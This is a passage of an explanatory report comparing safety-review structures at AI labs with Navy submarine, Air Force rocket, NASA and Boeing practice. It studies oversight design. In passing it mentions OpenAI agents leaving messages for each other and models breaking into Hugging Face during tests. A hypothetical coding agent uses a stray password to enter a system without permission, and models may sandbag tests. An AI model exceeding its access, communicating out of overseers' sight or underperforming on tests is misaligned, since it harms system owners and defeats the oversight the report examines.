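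The Navy's reactor program, Naval Reactors, is organized differently. It sets its own requirements, manages the work on reactors and checks compliance, and it makes safety part of everyone's job. Its separate safety group takes part in design decisions as an equal instead of imposing requirements afterward. NASA reported that the program had never had a reactor accident. The Navy has therefore done well with two different structures, both of which have technically strong staff, detailed requirements and frequent inspections. These shared features may matter more than separating the three offices.

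### Records, audits and overlapping careers

Everyone who authorizes, performs or certifies work on a finished submarine's SUBSAFE parts must sign for it. The Navy keeps these signed records, test results and approved exceptions for the life of the submarine. It will not certify the work without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it.

In a "vertical audit", auditors choose a few critical components and use the records to trace each one back as far as they can. They ask who installed the part, what training that person had, who inspected the work, who witnessed the test and where the metal came from. A second type of audit examines whether an organization's procedures still work, partly by watching people do the job. The Navy audits its own headquarters this way, as well as the shipyards.

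The Navy also needs experienced people to stay, because records preserve only what somebody wrote down. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran Naval Reactors for 34 years, and later directors have had eight-year terms. By 1998, Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It got permission to exceed its staffing limit and hire recent graduates while experienced engineers were still there to train them. By 2002 it had hired about 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of 300. This is an expensive but good way to pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, because new engineers can watch experienced ones judge when a result looks wrong. Sullivan still worried that further staff cuts would leave the command unable to oversee submarine work properly.

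The command also trains employees every year on past accidents. They watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy taught its staff about *Challenger* too, but NASA acknowledged in December 2002, six weeks before it lost *Columbia*, that it had not yet included *Challenger* in any formal training of this kind.

If a problem could affect another yard, a shipyard must send a preliminary report within 24 hours. Such a rule could have helped Bell Atlantic in June 1991, when its operations staff did not know that similar equipment had already failed in Los Angeles. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard held about 140 meetings a year to work out why particular mistakes had happened in its non-nuclear work. An agreement with the union barred managers from using the results to discipline workers, although a worker who hid a mistake could get into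 trouble.

### The steel supplier that falsified its tests

For about three decades, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, gave false test results for steel castings it supplied for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist there, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Federal prosecutors said she had changed failing strength and toughness results to passing ones for more than 240 batches of steel. The foundry's owner, Bradken, agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million. The fraud was discovered in 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered records.

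An auditor who asked for a Bradken toughness result could have received a complete, signed and false record, even though SUBSAFE should have been good at catching bad steel. Its vertical audits included a question about where to find the toughness results for a batch of metal. NASA's 2002 report praised the layers of checking on suppliers while the fraud was going on.

Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed. The Navy took extra steps to keep the affected submarines safe, which increased its costs and maintenance. An auditor can use a signature to identify who is responsible for a false result, but only after discovering that the result is false. Repeating some of the tests in an independent laboratory would probably have exposed the fraud much sooner.

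### Independent engineers for Air Force rockets

Unlike a submarine, a rocket can't return for repairs after launch. In *Mission Assurance*, Pawlikowski describes how the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates US spy satellites, check a rocket before launch. Pawlikowski was an Air Force general and the NRO's deputy director. The manufacturer and the government office buying the launch review the design and the hardware. Separate review teams at the Air Force and the NRO then provide what Pawlikowski calls "a third set of eyes". The Aerospace Corporation supports both organizations with technical analysis.

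Aerospace has its own engineers, test facilities and computer models, so it can do its own analysis instead of only commenting on the manufacturer's. Its staff can also stay with a program through most of development, whereas military officers change jobs often. In one case, an engine bearing failed in several test firings. Aerospace's engineers concluded from the test data that the probable cause was a change to a weaker material, together with low pressure in a gearbox. The Air Force then screened its other engines for both problems and replaced bearings where necessary.

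Aerospace advises the Air Force but does not make the final decision. Under the rules in force in 2008, the commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center certified a rocket one or two weeks before launch, after a review meant to get agreement from everyone involved, including Aerospace. By then, people had checked more than 2,000 items.

The Air Force had loosened this system during a wider effort to make military purchasing cheaper and simpler. *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms* (Lewis, Hastings and colleagues, 2019) dates the reforms to 1994–2000, while Pawlikowski places the changes to launch checking in the early 1990s. The Air Force's first two rounds of contracts for its next rockets, the Atlas V and Delta IV, were fixed-price commercial deals, and it bought extra checking only when individual launches needed it. The idea was reasonable, since an experienced manufacturer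 has its own reasons to avoid failures and government reviews can duplicate its work.

### Three failures and the Broad Area Review

On August 12, 1998, a Titan IV rocket carrying a National Reconnaissance Office satellite failed 41 seconds into its flight. Investigators found that damaged wiring insulation had probably caused short circuits, according to SpaceDaily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999). Two more Titan IVs failed in April 1999, leaving a missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit and a Milstar military communications satellite in a useless one. The three failures cost nearly $3 billion, according to an Air Force statement in Spaceflight Now's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999).

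Some of these losses were avoidable. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had not tested a software change before the Milstar launch. Aviation Week's *Missing the Obvious* found that people had known beforehand about the root causes of two of the period's prominent failures, which did more than $1.24 billion in damage. That knowledge did not prevent the failures, just as the messages that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026 did not stop anything.

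President Clinton asked for a report on the failures. The Air Force and the NRO asked a group led by Larry Welch, a retired general, to examine the whole launch process. The group's Broad Area Review, finished in November 1999, made 19 recommendations, including closer government involvement, more independent reviews and better engineering discipline. It also found that nobody was responsible for following a rocket from design to the delivery of its satellite to orbit. The Air Force later gave that responsibility to the commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center.

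The Air Force also changed how it paid for launches. Its new contracts set a fixed price for the rocket and the work on each launch, and paid separately for the manufacturer's costs of keeping engineers and facilities ready, so a company could keep specialists employed in a year with few launches. Pawlikowski wrote in 2008 that recent launches had been successful at "unprecedented levels".

### Did the return of independent checking make the difference?

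The Titan IV is the best rocket for comparison because it flew before, during and after the changes. The table divides its launches by the dates Lewis and colleagues give for the start of the reforms.

| Period | Launches | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1993, before the reforms | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 1994 to April 1999, during the reforms | 20 | 3 | 85% |
| May 1999 to 2005, after the failures | 12 | 0 | 100% |

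The success rate was almost the same before and during the reforms, although seven launches are too few to conclude much about the earlier period. The 12 successes afterward are encouraging but could partly be luck. If each launch had an 85 percent chance of success, the chance of 12 in a row would be about 14 percent. The Air Force put its historical success rate for all rockets at 94 to 95 percent, and at that rate the chance would be about 50 percent. The first of the 12 also flew before the Broad Area Review had finished.

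Earlier Titans had also failed under the old system. Eleazer's *Launch failures* describes a Titan 34D that exploded seconds after liftoff in April 1986, when some people still doubted that investigators had found the cause of a previous failure. Independent checking did not prevent the explosion, and some of the earlier methods the Air Force returned to in 1999 had failures of their own.

Lockheed Martin's internal problems are the most plausible rival explanation. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported large staff cuts in the previous year at the Denver unit that made the Titans. A week later, the newspaper reported that the company's own review panel blamed the loss of experienced people, weak accountability and too much emphasis on cost (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Warwick noted that the panel also criticized Lockheed Martin for merging two groups that dealt with quality and mission success.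 The company could have had these problems even if the government had changed nothing, and it started to correct them at about the same time as the Air Force began its own corrections.

The introduction of new rockets makes the later launch record harder to interpret. Engineers find and fix faults as they launch a rocket more often, a pattern the Aerospace Corporation calls reliability growth and uses in its predictions. They became more familiar with the Titan IV over time. The Atlas V and Delta IV, which replaced it, were new designs, so their designers deserve some of the credit for their success, along with their reviewers.

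The causes of the 1998 and 1999 failures are better evidence for independent checking than the success rates are. A careful outside engineer has a fair chance of finding mistakes like damaged wiring and an untested software change, especially if someone already suspects a problem. The reforms probably made such mistakes harder to catch, but the launch record can't show by how much.

More reviewers can also distract from necessary checks. In another *Launch failures* article, Eleazer describes how, before an Atlas launch, retired Aerospace officials raised concerns about two earlier failures and pressed for untested modifications. The meetings took so much time that nobody insisted on a simple inspection of a repaired engine, which would have revealed the fault that mattered. Middle managers made this worse by prioritizing briefings for their new chief over launch preparation.

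### What the checking cost, and who would pay for it

Sullivan's and Pawlikowski's accounts show where much of the money for these programs goes, though neither gives a total cost. The Navy pays for auditors, lifelong records and more engineers than it needs at any one time. The Air Force pays for Aerospace's staff and laboratories, and for manufacturers to keep their own specialists. Defense Daily quoted Wanda Austin, then Aerospace's chief executive, as saying that the cost of mission assurance was "minor" compared with the cost of launch problems. Her company makes its money from mission assurance, but she was probably right about the most expensive launches, because in 1999 a single failure could destroy a satellite worth around $1 billion.

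Checking also takes time. The Aerospace Corporation had worked with SpaceX for six years by the time the company's Falcon 9 rocket launched the first GPS III navigation satellite in December 2018, according to Aerospace's *Mission Success of Falcon 9 GPS III SVO1 Launch* (2018). An AI model that took six years to check would be out of date when it was released. Some of the six years went to checking the rocket for the first time, and later flights of the same design need less work. AI labs would benefit less from this because they replace their models so often.

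The Navy and Air Force can insist on all this because they are the customers. A shipbuilder can't sell an uncertified submarine to someone else. NASA's team summed up the safety office's protection from budget cuts as "no certification, no submarine". The government also bears much of the loss when a submarine sinks or a satellite ends up in the wrong orbit. A frontier lab would pay for extra checking itself and lose some customers to rivals, while other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model.

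Commercial pressure has also affected the Air Force's system. US launches have increased from roughly 10 a year to more than 100, and government engineers have cut back some independent analysis for rockets with a long record. In a recent article from The Aerospace Corporation, a staff member described the company's role as "an enabler, not a gatekeeper". It makes sense to spend less time on a rocket that has flown many times, but a reviewer who wants to be known for speeding up launches may find it harder to ask for a delay.

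Companies sometimes add reviewers despite competition. After its own launch failures, Boeing (1999) promised more independent reviews throughout the life of its rocket programs, as advised by a committee of outside experts that included a former secretary of the Air Force. Its customers could see that the rockets had failed, and Boeing argued that better quality would also lower costs and improve on-time delivery. An AI lab's customers might also demand more independent reviews after an obvious failure, but they have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people.

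## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table answers the four questions for each case. It describes the AI companies as of late 2026, except for Meta's 2025 plan for automated reviews. It describes the other organizations at the time of their main events.

| Case | Where did the reviewers sit? | What did they know? | Could they stop a release? | Did they stay responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
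| OpenAI | Inside research, plus a central advisory group and a board committee | How models behaved in tests, though some warnings stayed within one team | The board committee can; the advisory group recommends | Yes, through monitoring and incident work |
| Google | In Global Affairs, away from the model builders | Test results, with a promise of access to the builders | A forum in the builders' division approves releases | Yes, including research on users |
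| Microsoft | In a central corporate office | Mostly what product teams report | It can restrict sensitive uses | Unclear |
| Meta | Mostly in the product team itself | Answers to a questionnaire | Only where people still reviewed the project | Through audits of automated decisions |
| Anthropic | A named officer in senior management | Complete risk reports | Yes, since the officer must approve deployments | Yes, in regular reports |
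| Bell System | At Bell Labs, outside the factory | Designs, production records and complaints | Yes, if equipment failed inspection | Yes, through complaints |
| DuPont | In a central laboratory | Animal studies and workers' blood tests | No | Partly, mainly for workers |
| FDA and Vioxx | In a small office beside the one that approved drugs | Side-effect reports and patient studies | No | Yes, as their main job |
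| NASA, 2003 | In safety offices that relied on the shuttle program for money | Mostly the program's own analyses | They could object | Yes, but with few means of their own |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Among Boeing's engineers, acting for the FAA | Problems the FAA had not heard about | The FAA could, if someone told it enough | Yes, but they put off a known repair |
| Navy submarines | In a separate technical authority and safety office | Signed records, tests and audits | Yes | Yes, for the submarine's life |
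| Air Force rockets | In an outside nonprofit | Their own tests and computer models | No, an Air Force commander decides | Yes, across later launches |

Only the Bell System and the Navy clearly gave reviewers a separate place in the organization, direct access to evidence, the authority to stop work and a lasting role. Neither had to worry that a delay would send customers to a rival, but every AI company in the table does. Copying the Navy's organization chart would therefore not reproduce the conditions in which it works.

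### Distance and access

Reviewers who sit far from the builders usually hear less. After the FAA stopped appointing Boeing's reviewers individually, the reviewers had fewer informal conversations with the agency, and nobody told the FAA that a pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. OpenAI's directors depend on managers for most of what they know. When Google's weapons testers left DeepMind, they worried that they would hear less too.

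The Aerospace Corporation is an exception to this pattern. Although it is separate from the rocket manufacturers, its engineers worked out the probable cause of an engine bearing failure because they had the test data and the skill to analyze it. Bell's quality specialists also worked for a different company from the factory, and they made up for that by visiting the factory.

Closeness does not guarantee that a warning will reach the people who need it, either. Boeing's reviewers worked beside the designers and had the MCAS result in their own documents. The staff who saw agents leaving messages for each other and the people who later repaired the damage all worked at OpenAI.

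Separating testers from researchers matters most when a company does nothing to make up for it. A lab that moves its testers to another division could let them run early versions themselves, read the training logs and attend the researchers' meetings. Those arrangements would help more than a general promise of access.

### Who manages the reviewers

Reviewers who depend on the builders for money or promotion often struggle to stop them. The shuttle's safety staff lacked the resources to do detailed analyses. Some of Boeing's reviewers worried about what would happen if they reported pressure.

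*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of disasters in many industries, describes a similar failure in banking. An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that brought the bank down.

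But independence and the authority to stop a project are different things. DuPont's toxicologists worked outside the Teflon business but could not make the business stop using C8. The Aerospace Corporation has its own management but only advises. Conversely, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after putting safety under a research executive, and the Navy's reactor program has an excellent record even though it checks its own work.

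Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Checking for these four conditions is more useful than asking only about the reporting line. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate did little good when the dissent wasn't genuine. Their complaint that safety review in AI "lacks veto power" is now too broad, since OpenAI's board committee can halt a release and Anthropic's officer has to approve deployments. It is still unknown whether either would block a very valuable model.

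### What leaves with the people

A company can reassign every task and still lose the person who knew when to distrust an analysis's results. This probably happened when Boeing moved the Crater analyses to Houston. Lockheed Martin's own review panel blamed the company's rocket failures partly on the loss of experienced staff.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports the same problem in software. Some of the AI ethics staff interviewed had tried to document their companies' models and found that nobody fully understood a particular model because its original developers had left.

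Some reorganizations cause much less damage. Bell's inspection engineers changed employers in 1925 along with the designers they worked with. Google moved its 90 reviewers together, which should preserve what they know about testing, although they may now hear less from the model builders. The Navy hired young engineers while the older ones were still there to teach them.

The danger seems greatest when a reorganization separates people from the colleagues they would normally ask for help. It is hard to measure because nobody notices the missing knowledge until a case requires it. It is also easy to exaggerate, since Boeing's California engineers might have misjudged the foam too.

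### Responsibility after release

Bell's quality department used complaints from the operating companies to check its own standards. The Navy keeps records of each submarine's repairs and exceptions for as long as it keeps the submarine. In both organizations, people could compare what reviewers had expected with what happened.

NASA is the awkward case because it was responsible for the same shuttles for more than 20 years. It knew that foam fell off them and repaired the damage after each flight, but its staff gradually stopped treating the foam as a reason to worry. DuPont kept testing the tap water near its factory without telling the people who drank it. The FDA's safety office had a continuing duty to study drugs, but the office that approved them decided what to do about the findings.

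Staying responsible preserves evidence, but someone also has to ask occasionally whether the organization would accept the problem if it were new. The Navy did this when it reexamined SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s.

### How known problems become acceptable

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Diane Vaughan's explanation of the *Challenger* accident to AI labs. It compares that accident with the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had become used to working around minor faults. When a valve stuck open, they faced a combination of readings their training had not covered.

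The comparison identifies four ways an organization drifts toward failure. Pressure to produce puts the burden of proof on people who want caution. Past success makes a risky practice look safe. Divisions between departments keep information from the people who need it. Outside overseers become too close to the companies they oversee. Barkett and colleagues think all four are present in AI labs at once. If they are right, a lab could follow every step of its safety process and still become less careful, because its staff would judge each result against the last release that turned out fine.

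They recommend that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule a decision to halt, and that companies answer safety objections in writing. They also want a model to advance to wider use only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite rule the night before *Challenger* flew, when the launch would go ahead unless they could prove it was dangerous.

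The evidence that labs are drifting is weak. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", and that resignations and revised policies could equally come from companies learning as they go. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to normalizing risk.

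On that test, the recent record is mixed. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, just after its models had broken into Hugging Face, which looks like learning. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026 because of what competitors might do, which looks more like normalization. But Anthropic made that change openly and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's managers gradually came to accept foam losses. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A few revisions can't settle the question, and the test will be hard to apply when a safety incident and a rival's launch happen in the same month.

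### Interviews with AI ethics staff

Three interview studies asked people inside technology companies how much influence they had. In one, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI. The interviewees most commonly described unclear accountability and companies that acted only under outside pressure. Participants at a related workshop recommended giving veto power to people at several levels of a company.

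*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money for a product, and often heard from ethics staff only near the end of development. Staff who lacked formal authority relied on friendly contacts and persuasion. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower without any protection. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

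Ali and colleagues list frequent reorganizations as one of three main barriers to ethics work. Several interviewees mentioned them, but most of the detail comes from one intern, a doctoral student who had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what colleagues had already tried, so he risked repeating old projects. Ali and colleagues add that reorganizations could break up the relationships that ethics staff depend on. That is plausible, because people who work by persuasion lose more when their contacts move than people with a formal right to say no. But an intern has had little time to make contacts, and nobody measured how well a team worked before and after a reorganization.

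Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. They had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," although the company already had clear ethics guidelines and a release procedure. Several interviewees accepted that their job was to inform product managers, who would make the final decision. Ethics staff had a stronger position where the company required their review for every release, as it did privacy and security reviews.

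These studies describe technology companies up to the middle of 2023. Most of the interviewees worked on issues such as unfair treatment of different groups, and few would have tested whether a model could help with weapons. Since then, frontier labs have introduced capability thresholds and formal approvals. The samples are also limited to people who were willing to talk, and many of those Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Still, David Robinson made a similar complaint about haste when he left OpenAI in 2026, so the newer procedures have not removed the pressure to hurry.

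### A bad result ten days before launch

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to launch a coding agent in ten days. A tester runs it 200 times and finds that in six runs the agent used a password from a stray file to enter a system it had no permission to use. The tester can't tell whether the cause is a badly designed test or a fault in the model. Finding out, fixing the model and testing it again would take three weeks.

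If the tester works in research, the people who trained the model could hear about the result that afternoon and might recognize the cause at once. The head of research then has to weigh three weeks of extra work, which would delay the launch by about eleven days, against the next training run, which needs the same staff. If a quick fix satisfies the head of research, the product team may hear only that the researchers found a problem and dealt with it.

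A tester in the product organization would tell the launch manager first. The manager knows which customers plan to connect the agent to sensitive systems and can switch off its file access for them. But the manager has a launch date to meet and probably can't judge whether the behavior will show up in other ways. The agent would likely launch on time, with a restriction that covers the six known runs.

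With a central safety office, the result goes into a report. The office's staff may remember that another product uses the same model and warn that team too. A few days later, a committee of senior people reads the report and recommends a delay, and the chief executive then decides. By then, "six runs in 200" may have become "a small number of cases", and the tester may not be in the room to explain why those cases were worrying.

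A technical authority would already have a written requirement that the agent must not use passwords without permission. The launch manager would need a signed exception from an engineer with no stake in the launch date. The engineer could refuse, or approve the launch on condition that the agent has no network access until it passes a new test. But if nobody had thought to write such a requirement, the engineer would have little to enforce.

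A board committee can overrule all of these people and order a delay, but only if one of them tells it in time. Its members would probably receive a two-page summary and a recommendation from management. If the executives had decided that the test was faulty, the directors might not hear about it until after the launch.

A lot depends on whether a launch requires approval, either from a technical authority or under a rule. If it does, the product waits until someone signs; otherwise, the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it. It also matters whether the original result reaches anyone outside the tester's own organization. A lab could keep testers in research and still require them to send serious results, unedited, to a reviewer elsewhere on the same day.

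Testing earlier would help under every arrangement. If the tester had found the problem two months before launch, three weeks of work might not have delayed the launch. Ali and colleagues heard that reviews went better when staff joined at the design stage, which supports Mark Chen's case for involving safety staff early at OpenAI.

### Internal audit that reports to the board

Part-time directors need a way to find out whether managers are telling them enough. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a method that banks and large public companies already use, in which a team of internal auditors checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to senior executives. The people who make a product remain responsible for its risks, safety specialists advise and challenge them, and the auditors check whether both groups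 are doing their jobs.

In the coding agent example, auditors would not decide whether to launch, but they might have found months earlier that testers' numbers disappeared as reports moved up the company, and told the board. Schuett adds that auditors could test whether a lab follows its own safety framework, and could be a contact for employees who want to report misconduct internally.

Schuett sets out the proposal's drawbacks fairly. Audits create extra work and can delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Auditors also have to be good enough to spot a weak safety test, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett still concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. That seems right for OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee has strong powers but no publicly known oversight staff.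 Better information would help a board less if it were unwilling to confront the chief executive.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares options for what to audit and who should do it. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about its dangers, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work can hold up a launch. Audits of board oversight and decision-making cost less and stay useful for longer, but they reveal less about what a model can do. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outside firms but are less independent. Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

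Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent outsiders to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Companies normally pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, so the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

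Labs could sensibly use both inside and outside auditors. Inside staff can follow the work all year, and outsiders have less to lose by publishing bad news. Both would need to repeat some of the tests themselves, given how long false steel test results went unnoticed in the Navy's supply chain.

### How the labs' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A quarter of the total score was for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and how the board oversees the work. The table gives the results for the five companies discussed in earlier sections.

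| Company | Overall score | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |

A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 75 percent on risk governance, so companies could make much of the improvement without inventing anything new. OpenAI scored 90 percent for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board oversight, but zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a criterion on which most other companies scored zero. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50 percent.

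The grades are based on published documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. A company could also score well by promising to set up a committee, even if that committee never objected to anything. The graders had to use judgment, though they published their reasons. Their organization, SaferAI, had also helped G42, another of the 12 companies, write its framework.

Some of the scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company rewrote in 2026. They also gave all 12 companies zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic now lets its external reviewers publish criticism, and OpenAI's pilot has rules on when assessors may publish.

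### What the law fixes in place

Unlike a company's own framework, which it can rewrite, a legal duty still applies after a reorganization. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to decide and document who assesses whether their risk management is adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment.

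California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A vague framework may therefore be safer for the company than a precise one. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

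The same article says that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 but goes further on auditing. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

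These duties secure some of what reviewers need, because someone must prepare the incident report and deal with the auditor however often the company reorganizes. But the duties still let a lab choose where its reviewers sit, who decides their pay and whether they can delay a launch. European drug law is stricter in one respect, since it requires a drug company to give its qualified person some authority.

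### Limits of the comparison

Most of these cases are well documented because something went wrong. Suppose 100 companies had safety staff who depended on project managers for money, and five of those companies had disasters. An investigator who studied only those five would find the same weakness every time and might conclude that it caused the disasters, even though the other 95 companies had it too. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three disasters show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

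Successful reviews leave much less evidence than failed ones. No commission investigated what might have happened without the two delays that OpenAI's board committee formally requested. The Navy's submarine program and the Air Force's Titan launches partly correct this bias toward failures, since they include years without an accident, but better designs and more experience could explain some of the improvement.

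Experts can also disagree about a thoroughly studied failure. Kroll and colleagues use the loss of USS *Scorpion* as an example of rushed work, because the Navy had cut back the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan testified that the evidence suggested SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Both could be right, but the lesson for safety review is less clear than a short summary suggests.

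AI models also change much faster than aircraft or drugs. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, while the Aerospace Corporation spent six years working with SpaceX before one satellite launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Lessons about authority and reporting lines should stay useful longer than lessons about testing, because a company usually changes its board committee less often than its models.

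Testing also differs. An engineer can measure the wear on an O-ring, and the O-ring behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Stelling and colleagues note that AI systems might hide dangerous capabilities during tests, a behavior called sandbagging. Kroll and colleagues would object to making too much of such differences, because they argue that complex software has always surprised its makers and that calling AI entirely new gives companies an excuse to ignore what other industries learned. That is a good argument for keeping the organizational lessons, but it doesn't make a model's test results as reliable as O-ring measurements.

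The question about stopping a release misses dangers that arise during testing and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, came from tests inside OpenAI. Similarly, *Thresher* sank on a test dive, and C8 reached factory workers and local tap water because DuPont used it in manufacturing. The Navy now requires approval before a submarine's sea trials, and a drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before the first human trial. In November 2026, OpenAI added a comparable review before staff use. Google's rules for internal use are still looser than its rules for release.
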